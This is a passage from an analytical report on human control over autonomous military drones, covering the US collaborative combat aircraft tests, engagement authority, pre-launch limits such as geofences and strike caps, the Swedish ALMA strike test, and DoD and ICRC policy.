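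A larger span does not always mean less human authority, but keeping that authority may require more people. If a proper check takes one minute and supervisors should be busy no more than 70 per cent of the time, each can check seven strikes in ten minutes. Forty strikes in that time would need six supervisors, unless the commander had settled some of the decisions before launch. Sharing the work also takes effort. When the two OFFSET commanders ran the swarm together, one felt the workload had fallen, but the other felt it had risen, partly because it was hard to tell which of them had caused something near the boundary between their areas.

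## Collaborative combat aircraft

Most people who supervise drones do so from the ground. The pilot who directs a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) will be flying a fighter in the same battle, where the enemy can shoot at both. The US Air Force is buying two designs, the YFQ-42A Vengeance from General Atomics and the YFQ-44A Fury from Anduril. Both are jets that can fire air-to-air missiles. (The Y marks a prototype, and the production versions are the FQ-42 and FQ-44.)

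### "Software sold separately"

In a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), one program handles flight autonomy, including take-off and landing, and another handles mission autonomy. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* (2026), mission autonomy software takes basic directions from a pilot and works out the complex actions needed to carry them out. The Air Force uses "mission autonomy" even when only one aircraft is flying, such as for a program that lets a single jet patrol an area by itself. Its term is therefore broader than mission-level autonomy, which concerns dividing tasks among a group.

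The two kinds of software connect through a government-owned standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA). According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*, A-GRA is meant to prevent "vendor lock", in which a buyer cannot change suppliers without replacing the whole product. On the YFQ-42A, A-GRA governs how one company's mission software exchanges data with another company's aircraft.

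In a simplified example, the mission software calculates that the jet should reach a certain point in two minutes. It sends that instruction in a standard form, and the aircraft's flight controls work out the throttle setting and control-surface movements. A different aircraft would need different movements, but the instruction would be the same. The aircraft also reports its position, fuel and detections in a standard form, so a new mission program can use them without anyone redesigning the jet.

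Changing the software still takes work. Engineers from Anduril and the software company Shield AI spent several months connecting Shield AI's program to the YFQ-44A's flight controls and testing the combination in simulation. Programs that comply with A-GRA share an interface but can behave differently, because they can assign very different values to a missile or the aircraft. Replacing one program with another could make a wingman take more risks while it looked and handled exactly as before, so a pilot would need to know which program was aboard.

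### The tests of 2026

The first test of mission software on a CCA took place in February. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* (2026) describes a YFQ-42A running Sidekick, a program from Collins Aerospace, part of the defence company RTX. Someone switched on the autonomy mode from a ground console, and an operator on the ground then sent the aircraft commands for more than four hours. The company reported that the aircraft followed them "with high accuracy". The operator chose what the aircraft did next throughout the flight, while the software controlled how it carried out each command.

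The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) reports that an F-22 pilot also directed a drone from the air that month. The drone was an MQ-20, an older General Atomics jet standing in for a CCA, and the pilot had it change its route, fly patrols and carry out simulated engagements.

On 26 February Anduril announced that a YFQ-44A had used two companies' mission software on one flight. According to Anduril's *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software* (2026), the aircraft took off and flew itself to a set point, where Shield AI's program, Hivemind, took over for test manoeuvres. Anduril then switched to its own program, Lattice, which repeated them. Shield AI's *Hivemind Successfully Completes First CCA Flight Test Aboard Anduril’s YFQ-44A Aircraft* (2026) adds that Hivemind handled changes to its mission during the flight. People had chosen the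 manoeuvres and the moment of the switch. The flight was good evidence that A-GRA works, but it tested the connection between software and aircraft more than it tested tactics.

In July the Air Force announced that a YFQ-44A had become the first CCA to fire a missile, an AIM-120 medium-range air-to-air weapon. Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026) reports that the missile was inert and the target was digital. Anduril described the test as "an end-to-end, beyond-line-of-sight strike against a simulated target", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Air Force reaches CCA milestone with live-firing of missile* (2026). The test showed that the aircraft could launch the missile on command, but not that a person or software could tell an enemy jet from an airliner at that distance.

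Crewed fighters flew beside both designs over the summer without controlling them. D'Urso (2026) reports in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* that an F-22 pilot first took control of a CCA in early October. The Air Force called the pilot an "airborne 'quarterback'" who gave "high-level tactical directives" to a single YFQ-44A. The drone's software turned these into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The F-22 will be the first fighter to work with CCAs in service.

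All these flights involved one CCA at a time, but Shield AI says that Hivemind also flew several in formation. *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation* (Comoglio, 2026) dates the formation flight to 26 October, although the news came out only in November. *FQ-44A Fury* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026) identifies the aircraft as two YFQ-44As flying over a Nevada test range. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that they also practised tactics for fighting enemy aircraft beyond visual range.

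The jets' tactics matter more than their formation flying, which only requires each jet to keep its place relative to the other. In a long-range fight, the pair must also settle which jet takes which target, which fires first and when each turns away. Software could make these decisions in flight or follow a pattern that engineers had rehearsed, and the difference might appear only if one of the jets dropped out partway through the fight.

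A US Navy test is a clearer example of an order that covers a group. NAVAIR (2026), the Navy's aviation procurement command, describes a simulated F/A-18 fighter that acted as mission leader and directed jet-powered target drones to defend several patrol areas. When simulated enemy aircraft tried to enter, the drones responded "according to their mission tasking". The mission leader had given the order before the intruders arrived. How much the software had to decide depends on how closely that tasking specified the response.

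The YFQ-42A fired its first missile in November over the China Lake range in California, becoming the first collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) to fire one from an internal bay (D'Urso, 2026, *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay*). Carrying missiles inside makes an aircraft harder to detect by radar, which suits it to the most dangerous positions at the front of a battle (Rogoway, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*). An enemy is also most likely to jam the pilot's link there.

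### Contracts and fleet plans

The Air Force committed to both aircraft before either had fired a missile. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* reports that General Atomics and Anduril both received production contracts on 17 June 2026 under Increment 1, the programme's first phase, four months ahead of schedule. The Air Force plans to buy more than 150 CCAs by the end of the decade and eventually field about 1,000. Trevithick reports an intermediate goal of at least 500 by 2032, so the fleet would have to more than triple in about two years.

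The Air Force did not disclose what the aircraft contracts were worth. Shephard Media's *June drone digest* (2026) gives an outside estimate of $4.5 billion for the first 150 aircraft, or about $30 million each. The Air Force requested $2.37 billion for the programme for fiscal 2027, more than half of it for research and development.

Six companies won places on a separate six-year contract for mission software: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Collins and Shield AI. The Air Force is initially funding Anduril, Collins and Shield AI, which will compete in two six-month rounds. It plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027 but can buy licences from any of the six throughout the contract. Shield AI (2026) says its part of the work involves several autonomous aircraft operating together "under human supervision".

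The Air Force will pay the full licence fee only if the software meets its users' needs, and will base the payment on their feedback and on combat performance. This gives suppliers a reason to listen to pilots. But if "combat performance" counts successful attacks and ignores occasions when holding fire was right, suppliers also have a reason to make the software more likely to attack.

### Who may release a weapon

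Officially, a person holds engagement authority over every CCA. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons". The decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator", who keeps command and control of the aircraft at all times. But in the same announcement, General Dale White, who oversees major weapon programmes for the Pentagon, said the tests showed that a CCA could carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

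UK Defence Journal reconciles the two statements by saying that a person sets the parameters and authorises the attack, and the aircraft then carries out parts of the sequence. This makes sense because a missile launch includes steps that a pilot doesn't need to approve individually, such as turning towards the target and passing the target's position to the missile.

Much depends on the parameters. A pilot might select one enemy aircraft on a display and let the CCA fire once it was in range, or might permit attacks on any aircraft that crossed a set line in the next ten minutes. In both cases a person has authorised the release of a weapon, and the Air Force could say that a human made the decision. But the second order gives permission in advance to attack whichever aircraft cross the line. The Air Force's public statements do not settle which of these orders it would allow.

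They also leave open whether the aircraft would continue or hold fire if the link failed after the pilot had authorised an attack but before the missile launched. Holding fire fits the promise of human control "at all times" much better, but it would let an enemy cancel an attack by jamming the radio. Officials have been secretive about the mission software from the start. In July 2024 they said that five companies were working on it but withheld their names for security reasons, and the Air Force first confirmed in February 2026 that Collins and Shield AI were still competing.

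The person in control may also change during a mission. Trevithick reports that the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps want their operators to be able to pass drones to one another. The services need a rule for whether a CCA's permission to attack continues when, for example, a Navy pilot takes it over. The safer rule would be to cancel the permission until the new pilot renews it.

Allies face the same problem with an additional chain of command. The closest foreign comparison is the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which Boeing developed in Australia to work with crewed aircraft, as the American CCAs do. Rogoway notes that Australia and Turkey have already carried out missile firings similar to the American ones. In July 2026 an American test squadron took F-15EX fighters to Japan to try out teaming with a Ghost Bat, according to the U.S. Air Force. The trial shows that the drone and the crewed aircraft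 need not come from the same country's programme. If an American pilot directed an Australian drone in combat, the two governments would have to agree beforehand whose rules on the use of force applied. The Netherlands may need similar agreements, since it will acquire prototype CCAs through a partnership, according to Air Combat Command.

### Directing wingmen or approving plans

The word "quarterback" suggests a leader who calls the play, but Shield AI describes a larger role for its Hivemind software. It says Hivemind "assumes the role of a human pilot or operator". In mid-February 2026 the company also said the software could complete missions "without human intervention", but by the end of the month it was saying "as part of a human-machine team" instead.

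The pilot may end up only accepting or rejecting plans that the software has made. The Air Force does not describe the job this way, but Lieutenant General Cropsey's wish for simple decisions could lead to this, since the simplest choice to give a busy pilot is yes or no.

Suppose an F-22 pilot is leading three CCAs when two enemy jets appear 100 km away. The two sides are closing at 2,000 km/h, and the CCAs should fire by 50 km, which leaves 90 seconds. If flying the F-22 takes half the pilot's attention, 45 seconds remain for the drones. The software proposes sending one CCA against each enemy and keeping the third in reserve. The pilot suspects that the two jets are bait for a larger force and would prefer to keep all three CCAs together. Accepting the plan would take a couple of seconds. Giving each CCA a new order would take 15 seconds, so redirecting all three would use the full 45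 and leave no time to check the result.

The pilot is formally free to choose either course, but the shortage of time strongly favours accepting the software's plan. Rejecting it may not help, because the software might propose the next-best plan by the same scores, which do not account for the pilot's suspicion. The pilot would have much more influence by giving a short order such as "stay together", which the software would treat as a limit on every new plan. Such an order would take perhaps five seconds and would convey a judgement that the pilot cannot express by only accepting or rejecting plans.

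Human flight leaders also don't plan every turn for their wingmen, and nobody concludes from this that the wingmen are in command. In the October test, the pilot gave directives and the software then carried out manoeuvres, so the pilot did more than approve plans. The doubt is therefore too broad if it covers the mission's goals, which the pilot can set before the enemy appears. It is more justified for the division of tasks and the timing of attacks, especially as each pilot leads more aircraft.

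The Air Force could test this in its trials by recording how often pilots changed a proposed plan, how long the change took, and what the aircraft did while the pilots were deciding. If pilots accepted nearly every plan, the trials should also include plans with deliberate mistakes, to find out whether the pilots agreed with the plans or had stopped checking them.

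## Limits set before launch: target lists, areas and time

A fighter pilot may have 45 seconds to judge a plan for three drones, but a commander on the ground can spend hours before launch deciding what to prohibit in any plan. These limits can also still apply when jamming cuts the radio link. All seven kinds of limit below could apply to the launcher hunt.

| Limit | What the software checks | One way it fails |
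|---|---|---|
| Named target | Whether an object is at the given coordinates or matches a stored picture | The launcher has left and a bus has parked in its place |
| Target profile | Whether the object's sensor features score above a threshold | A crane lorry or a decoy scores above it too |
| Kill box | Whether the target is inside the area while the box is open | Civilians drive in after the box opens |
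| Geofence | Whether a position is inside the boundary | Jamming corrupts the position |
| Time window | Whether the deadline has passed | The deadline arrives while a drone is diving |
| Strike cap | Whether a counter has reached its maximum | Drones out of contact count only their own strikes |
| Conditions for return | Battery charge, damage, loss of the radio link | The enemy sends the group home by jamming it |

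A named target goes out of date faster than the other limits. A launcher that drives off at 40 km/h could be 13 km from its stored coordinates after 20 minutes. A target profile covers the launcher wherever it goes, as well as launchers nobody knew about. It also covers anything else with the same features. Often nobody has written those features down. Instead, engineers train a neural network on pictures, the network gives each object a score, and the commander's limit is a threshold on that score.

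A kill box is a defined area in which specified attacks may go ahead without further coordination with other forces. A pilot attacking inside it does not have to clear each attack with the artillery, for instance, but must still identify the target. A group controller that treated everything in the box as an approved target would turn a rule about coordination into authority to engage.

A geofence may limit where a drone goes or where it uses force. To check a position, the software can draw a line outwards from it and count how often the line crosses the boundary. An odd number means the position is inside. Choosing which position to check is harder. A drone 50 m inside the boundary can hit a house 50 m outside it, so to limit the use of force, the software has to check the target's position. To limit flight, it has to check where the drone will be in a few seconds, because the drone needs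 room to turn.

If jamming blocks satellite navigation, the drone must estimate its position from its own movement. With a speed error of 1 m/s, the estimate drifts by 600 m in ten minutes. Software designed to allow for this drift would move the boundary inwards by 600 m on every side, leaving about 77 of the 100 square kilometres. Spoofing, in which the enemy broadcasts false satellite signals, can be worse, because the software may calculate a precise but wrong position and therefore add no margin.

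Accurate positions are little help if the map is old, since it may leave out a camp that displaced families set up last month. Most of these limits also describe places and objects, not what people do. The law of war forbids attacks on people who have clearly surrendered, but a profile based on a launcher's shape and heat doesn't include signs of surrender such as raised hands. A launcher also still matches the profile after the commander's own troops capture it. Civilians who enter the square after launch don't affect the plan unless the software is also set to detect them, which requires a second profile with its own errors.

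### One drone's limit and the group's limit

Suppose each of the four strike drones is allowed one strike, and the enemy has shot down the relay. All four detect the launcher near the barn, but none receives the others' messages. The first drone destroys it. The wreck is hot and still looks roughly like a launcher, so the other three attack it too, perhaps while people from the farm are coming to help. The same place is struck four times even though no drone exceeds its limit.

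Risk adds up across attacks even when each one stays within its limit. If a drone may attack whenever the chance of harming a bystander is at most 5 per cent, four permitted attacks can carry a chance of almost 19 per cent that at least one of them harms a bystander.

A limit on the whole group normally needs a shared record, such as a list of places already hit. *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), by the Swedish company Scaleout, describes such a record for detections. The drones send updates when they have a radio link and store them when they don't, so their copies eventually agree, but possibly too late to enforce a strike limit.

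A commander can avoid this problem by dividing the limit among the drones before launch, so that a cap of four becomes one permit for each strike drone. To prevent repeated strikes on one place, the commander could also give each drone its own quarter of the square. But if three launchers are in the same quarter, two will escape because the other drones cannot use their permits there. Alternatively, the commander could require any drone that loses contact to hold fire.

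### Ten launchers among 200 civilian vehicles

Suppose the square contains 10 launchers and 200 civilian vehicles. The target profile recognises 90 per cent of launchers and mistakes 5 per cent of civilian vehicles for launchers. It therefore marks 9 launchers and 10 civilian vehicles, and the chance that a marked object really is a launcher is

$$\frac{0.9\times 10}{0.9\times 10+0.05\times 200}=\frac{9}{19}\approx 47\%$$

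More than half the marked objects are wrong, even though the error rate sounds low, because there are twenty civilian vehicles for every launcher.

The boundary does not help, since all 19 objects are inside it. If the vehicles are evenly spread, halving the area would halve the number of both kinds of mark and leave the proportion unchanged. A cap of four strikes limits the drones to attacking at most four civilian vehicles, however bad the profile is. If they chose among the 19 objects at random, about two of the four strikes would be on civilian vehicles, and the chance of at least one such strike would be 97 per cent. Ranking the objects by score should improve on this, unless the features that made civilian vehicles match the profile also give them high scores.

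The cap is also hard to exceed in this mission because there are four strike drones and each can attack only once, so jamming that can shift a boundary still can't make a fifth attack possible. But the cap does not limit how many people one explosion harms, and the count starts again when someone launches another group.

A stricter threshold would reduce the misidentifications that lead to wrong strikes. If the system recognised 70 per cent of launchers and mistook only 1 per cent of civilian vehicles for launchers, it would mark 7 launchers and 2 civilian vehicles. Choosing among them at random would then produce about one wrong strike instead of two, but the system would miss two more launchers. A commander should decide whether to accept that trade-off, although an engineer may set the threshold.

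### The Swedish test

In January 2026 a small drone at a Swedish test range detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and attacked it with explosives. This account is from InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026), which summarises a report by the technology site TechRadar. People set the parameters and pressed the start button, and a pilot stood by but did not intervene. In the TechRadar report, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, Amir (2026) writes that the drone relied on a "human-drawn map", which presumably marked where it could operate.

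The aircraft was an ALMA, from a BAE Systems Bofors project to build cheap attack drones, and Scaleout supplied the artificial intelligence. "NATO-backed" refers to Scaleout's place in a NATO programme, not to approval of a weapon. Uppsala University's *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO* (2025) announced Scaleout's place, and 24 Канал's *Шведський стартап розробив малу ШІ-модель для автономного розпізнавання й атаки цілей дронами* (2026) identifies the programme as DIANA, NATO's accelerator for defence technology.

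Scaleout's own accounts support only part of the story. *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* confirms that software aboard the ALMA selected targets according to "mission requirements". In the longer account of February 2026, a weighted formula ranks all detected objects by criteria that people can configure for the mission, and a more important object that comes into view can replace the current target without an operator. But that account names a different aircraft, the Airolit S1, and different targets (a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle), and it mentions no weapon release, so it may describe another flight. Scaleout describes the setting as "deep in the Swedish arctic", although the test site, Karlskoga, is about 800 km south of the Arctic Circle. According to InternetUA, BAE's press release on the event did not mention the hit.

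*Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* (Downing, 2026) describes the drones as needing no outside communications. But the radio link stayed up throughout the January test, so the pilot could presumably have intervened.

Pixel Magazine's *Start-up da NATO leva IA autónoma a drones de reconhecimento e ataque* (2026) reports that the screen in the demonstration showed an identification probability of 89 per cent before the automatic strike. Taken literally, about one such identification in nine is wrong. The figure may not carry over from a test range to a place with many civilian vehicles, because a network that scores each picture separately does not account for how rare real targets are nearby.

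With Scaleout's method of estimating distance, misidentifying a vehicle can also lead the software to place it inside the permitted area by mistake. The software calculates an object's distance from its apparent size and the known size of that type of vehicle. If it mistakes a truck 2.5 m high for a launcher 4 m high, it will place the truck at 800 m when it is 500 m away. A drone flying towards the square could therefore place a truck inside the boundary while the truck was still outside. The error shrinks as the drone approaches, and Scaleout reports final position estimates within 1 to 2 m in its tests, but an early error could still put the truck on the target list.

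A learned profile can also change after a commander has approved it. According to 24 Канал, Scaleout's technology can adapt a model trained in the desert for use in a city within a day. The company also describes sending new models to whole swarms without manual work. An identically worded order to attack launchers might then cover different vehicles on Tuesday than on Monday.

### American policy and the Red Cross's proposals

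The main U.S. rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). Tan reports that a 2026 presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to review and update this directive within 90 days. Under the 2023 text, a weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from the operator. The directive sets no maximum area, duration or number of strikes, so it does not rule out the launcher hunt's 100 square kilometres and 90 minutes.

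An attack on something the commander did not intend as a target counts as an "unintended engagement", even if the software respected every limit. The directive requires the Pentagon to reduce such attacks to acceptable levels, and specifies that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. Someone must therefore decide whether 10 wrong marks out of 19 are acceptable.

The directive also distinguishes between an operator selecting a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, and selecting a type of target, such as a model of tank. Tan describes a swarm sent to attack a formation that aircraft detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt them one by one. At 40 km/h, the tanks could be anywhere in a circle of about 560 square kilometres. Searching all of it would be much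 closer to hunting a type of tank than to attacking a chosen formation.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, proposed stricter limits in May 2021. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand or predict. For other autonomous weapons, it recommends legal limits on the types of target, for example allowing only objects that are military by nature. It also recommends limiting the duration, area and scale of use so that people can exercise judgement over a specific attack. It further proposes restricting use to places without civilians and requiring supervision by people who can intervene in time. States have not made these recommendations law.

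The launcher hunt meets some of these proposals. Launchers are military by nature, but an ordinary truck becomes a military target only through its use, so the truck worth 3 points in the earlier example would come off the list. A strike cap limits the scale. But with 200 civilian vehicles in the square, the mission would fail the requirement to keep such weapons away from civilians, and losing the relay could end effective supervision.

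### Does authority stay with whoever set the limits?

According to the argument from prior authorisation, a commander with authority to engage launchers in a given area permits a range of attacks, and the software only picks from that range. Each strike therefore uses the commander's authority, and the commander answers for it.

*United States, Use of Autonomous Weapons*, Danzin's teaching case on the ICRC's website, reproduces a paper by the US Congressional Research Service that supports this view. According to the paper, American policy on human judgement over force requires people to take part in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not to control it manually. The Israeli Harpy drone, in service since the 1990s, is a precedent. It can find and attack radars whose positions were unknown at launch. Its target profile is narrow, because few civilian objects transmit like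 an air-defence radar.

In *The Army has received its first swarm drones*, from Norway's defence research institute (FFI), the researcher Bjerknes makes a similar distinction, in which the operator decides what should happen and the software decides how. But in the example given, the swarm only finds the targets, and a person then decides what to do about them. The division is harder to maintain when the software also chooses which targets to attack.

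The strength of the argument depends on how much the order leaves open. If the order names a single target, the drones have only one option. If it marks 19 objects and allows four strikes, each on a different object, the drones could attack any of 3,876 sets of four. Widening the order changes the figures as follows.

| Order | Launchers or other real targets marked | Civilian vehicles marked | Share wrong | Possible sets of four |
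|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers, 100 km², one search | 9 | 10 | 53% | 3,876 |
| Launchers, 400 km², one search | 9 | 40 | 82% | 211,876 |
| Launchers, 100 km², six searches | 10 | 53 | 84% | 595,665 |
| Any military vehicle, 100 km², one search | 36 | 40 | 53% | 1,282,975 |

The second row assumes that the larger area has four times as many civilian vehicles but no more launchers. The third row covers six hours of searching, at one search an hour. It assumes that each search has an independent 5 per cent chance of marking each civilian vehicle and that marked vehicles stay on the list. Errors about the same vehicle tend to repeat, so the real total might be lower, though new traffic would raise it. The last row adds 30 other military vehicles and assumes that the broader profile wrongly matches 20 per cent of civilian vehicles as military.

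If every marked object were a launcher, the commander might be content with any four, however many possible sets there were. A larger area or a longer search increases the share of civilian vehicles. A broader profile leaves that share unchanged here, but it adds fuel trucks to the real targets, and the weights in the software determine which of them the drones attack. The profile might also match a military ambulance, which the law protects.

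The commander may be responsible in all four cases, but did not make the same decision in each. A commander who launches knowing that the profile will mark about 9 launchers and 10 civilian vehicles has decided to accept those odds, even if wrongly, while one who has heard only that the profile has a 5 per cent error rate has not considered them.

Generals also keep their authority when they give broad orders to people, but people, like the paratroopers in Normandy, can judge what they find and answer for what they do. If software receives an equally broad order, nobody in the target area can do this. Prior authorisation is therefore convincing as an exercise of command when the area is small, the time short, the target profile narrow and the strike cap low, because the commander can then foresee most of what may happen. If the order is to attack any military vehicle across hundreds of square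 kilometres, we can tell from the authorisation who is responsible, but not who chose the targets.

A commander could keep a longer mission within narrow limits by renewing the permission. For example, the group could receive six one-hour orders instead of one six-hour order, with a person checking the latest marks and the civilian traffic before each one. This would require a working radio link every hour, and a mission lasting weeks would need hundreds of renewals.

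## Drones that sense, jam and relay signals

In the launcher hunt, the commander's hourly renewals would have to go through the relay. The group controller chooses where the relay flies, where the two scouts look and when the jammer transmits. None of these four drones carries a weapon, so limits such as a strike cap don't apply to them. But their movements affect which targets a person hears about and whether that person can still stop an attack.

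### Where the scouts look

An object can get onto the target list only if a scout has looked at it. Sending a scout along the main road instead of over the woods therefore changes what the group may attack, even though the target profile stays the same.

Second looks matter too. In the earlier example with 200 civilian vehicles, the profile marked 9 launchers and 10 civilian vehicles, so each mark had a 47 per cent chance of being right. Suppose a scout looks again from another side, with the same error rates and errors independent of the first look. The chance that an object marked twice is a launcher is

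$$\frac{0.9\times 9}{0.9\times 9+0.05\times 10}=\frac{8.1}{8.6}\approx 94\%$$

If the second look does not mark the object, the chance falls to 9 per cent. Suppose the supervisor approves a strike only when the chance is above 90 per cent, and the scouts have time to check 5 of the 19 objects. Every strike still needs the supervisor's approval, but only the five objects that the controller picked for checking can qualify.

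Controllers often choose where to look by information gain, the amount by which a look should reduce uncertainty. For a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with probability $p$, the uncertainty in bits is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Uncertainty, measured in bits, is 1 when the chances are even and 0 when the answer is certain. For a mark with a 47 per cent chance of being right, a second look should reduce the uncertainty from about 1 bit to 0.38, a gain of 0.62 bits. For an object that is 95 per cent certain to be a launcher, the same look gains only 0.13 bits, so the scout goes to the more doubtful object.

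That is sensible if the only question is whether an object is a launcher, but it means the scout leaves the near-certain launcher without checking whether anyone is standing beside it. Adding a question about bystanders may not change this. A 5 per cent chance of bystanders has an uncertainty of 0.29 bits, so even a perfect answer gains less than half as much information as the look at the doubtful mark. Information gain depends on how unsure the software is, not on how bad a mistake would be. Designers can correct for this by weighting each question by how serious a wrong answer would be.

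### Where the relay flies

Suppose the relay can reach drones up to 6 km away and has a stronger link to the commander. From the centre of the square it covers about 95 of the 100 square kilometres, all but the corners. If it moves 3 km north to support an attack there, it covers only 72, and the drones near the southern edge lose contact.

Moving a relay drone can cut other drones off from their commander. If the commander has ordered drones to hold fire whenever they lose contact, the move prevents them from attacking. Without that order, they may still attack, and nobody can call them back.

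A controller needs some score for connectivity, such as the number of drones with a path to the commander or the amount of data that gets through. The second score gives more weight to the scouts' links, because video takes up far more bandwidth than an order to break off. The link that carries a recall order would add almost nothing to that score until someone needed it. Longer chains of links are also less dependable. If each link works 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a chain of three works about 86 per cent of the time.

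### When the jammer transmits

Suppose the jammer can transmit for six minutes before its battery runs low, and a strike drone needs two minutes to cross the area that the launcher's radar covers. The software chooses when to switch the jammer on, and so sets a deadline for the human supervisor. The supervisor then has at most four minutes to approve an attack that will finish before the jamming stops.

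Jamming can also drown out the group's own messages. To limit this, the controller can use different frequencies for the group's links, point the jammer's antenna away from the other drones, or pause the jamming at intervals. If the jammer transmits for nine seconds out of every ten, a recall order may be delayed by up to nine seconds, in which time a drone at 100 km/h flies 250 m.

Transmitting also gives away the jammer's position. US Army official Laurence Mixon warns in Breaking Defense's *Army will seek new airborne jammer, lightweight ground EW in 2026* (2025) that "once you emit, you are a target". The Army therefore wants to separate its soldiers from their transmitters. A controller that switches on the only jammer accepts some risk of losing it.

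### Scheduling them together

The best choice for one drone can spoil the plan for another. A scout's picture is useless to the supervisor if the relay is out of range, and a strike drone that arrives before the jamming starts may not survive. The controller therefore compares whole schedules for the next few minutes. In simplified form, it might score each one as

$$S=V+aI+bC-dF$$

where $V$ is the expected value of the strikes from task allocation, $I$ is the information gained, $C$ is the number of drones in contact with the commander, and $F$ is the number of messages lost to the group's own jamming. The weights $a$, $b$ and $d$ put these on one scale. The software carries out the first step of the best schedule it can find and then plans again.

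A schedule for attacking a launcher in the north might run as follows.

| Minute | What the drones do | Effect on the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | A scout takes a second look | Confidence rises to 94% or falls to 9% |
| 2–4 | The relay moves north | The southern drones drop out of contact |
| 4–5 | The scout sends its latest picture | The supervisor approves or refuses the strike |
| 5–7 | The jammer transmits and a strike drone flies in | New warnings and recall orders may arrive late |
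| 7–8 | The jammer stops and the scout checks the result | The supervisor learns what the drone hit |

If a bus pulls up beside the launcher in minute 6, the scout may detect it while jamming blocks its warning. The supervisor would have approved the strike based on information that was accurate two minutes earlier.

Adding the terms together also lets a gain in one make up for a loss in another. If $b$ is 1, a strike worth 3.6 points outweighs losing contact with three drones. A designer who doesn't want the software to make that trade has to turn contact into a fixed requirement.

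### American launched effects

The US Army is buying drones for such mixed groups under the name "launched effects". *Launched Effects Program Accelerates Battlefield Reach* (Marino, 2026) describes them as small, low-cost aircraft or payloads launched from the air or the ground. Soldiers in operational units first tried them in August 2025, and the Army wants every division to have them by the end of 2026.

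At Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026, two drones with infrared sensors found and reported a threat, and a third, armed drone struck it. Ballew (2026), in *Seeing Further, Striking Deeper*, adds that such drones can work together as a "wolfpack" to overwhelm air defences. He does not say whether people or software chose where the two sensing drones looked. Reconnaissance drones at the same exercise sent target coordinates back to the corps, a headquarters above the division. Officers there would normally be far from the target and would depend on the drones' sensors and links for information about it.

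The Atlas system gives the soldier a more direct view of the evidence. It pairs an attack drone called Storm with a scout drone that sends live video to a handheld controller, according to the U.S. Army's *101st ABN DIV (AA) first to employ Aevex Atlas technology at JRTC*. The soldier still sees only what is in front of the scout's camera. *The U.S. Army Integrates AEVEX Disruptor During Exercise Arcane Thunder 26* (Buchanan and Thovson, 2026) describes a long-range drone meant for reconnaissance beyond 1,000 km.

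One drone model can fill several of these roles. Raytheon says its Coyote can be used for surveillance, strikes, electronic warfare and communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Picks 3 Vendors for Launched Effects-Short Range Tech Demo*. Two drones of the same model might therefore fall under different rules if they carry different payloads.

### Russian drones that relay for one another

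Russian drones in Ukraine provide evidence from combat of how much difference a relay can make. People steer these drones, so they are not an example of mission-level autonomy, but their radio modems route signals automatically. Most of the published detail comes from Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence ministry.

Russia has put these modems on Shahed attack drones, which it also calls Geran, and on Gerberas, small foam drones used for reconnaissance and relaying. Euromaidan Press' *Russian drones build self-healing relay chains using Chinese tech* (2025) quotes Beskrestnov explaining that each modem relays signals for the others, and that signals take another route if one drone drops out. Beskrestnov says the rest can still relay data after 80 per cent of the drones are gone. This is possible only if the remaining drones are still within radio range of one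 another.

In one attack that United24 Media describes, two drones stayed high and relayed signals to two others, which descended to strike. Russia uses no more than two or three relays in a chain because each one adds delay. The drones also tend to fly close together when they attack, because this produces a stronger signal that is harder to jam.

bne IntelliNews' *Russia updates its drones to hit moving targets using "mesh" radios* reports that the radio link lets an operator redirect a Geran-2 in flight to a moving target other than its original one. Analysts at KI Insights describe a strike on a gas condensate plant in Poltava region in which a unit was still piloting the drone when it was about 125 km from Russian-controlled territory.

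Both sides therefore fight over the relays. Ukrainian officials said in February 2026 that Ukraine had destroyed stations in Belarus that linked Russian operators to drones in flight (DroneXL, 2026). Russia had already begun using modems on additional frequencies, which complicates Ukrainian countermeasures, according to *Russian Shahed and Gerbera drones form radio network for real-time control* (Haladei, 2025).

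Access to the network can also depend on a licence. Euromaidan Press' *For first time, Russia merged two separate drone types* reports that Russia has controlled Molniya drones through Gerbera relays, which a licensing restriction had previously prevented.

### What American policy exempts

The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous weapons that use lethal or non-lethal force, whether kinetic (physical impact or explosion) or non-kinetic. It does not apply to unarmed platforms. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment are exempt from this review. The exemption does not mention jamming, but jamming a radar fits its wording.

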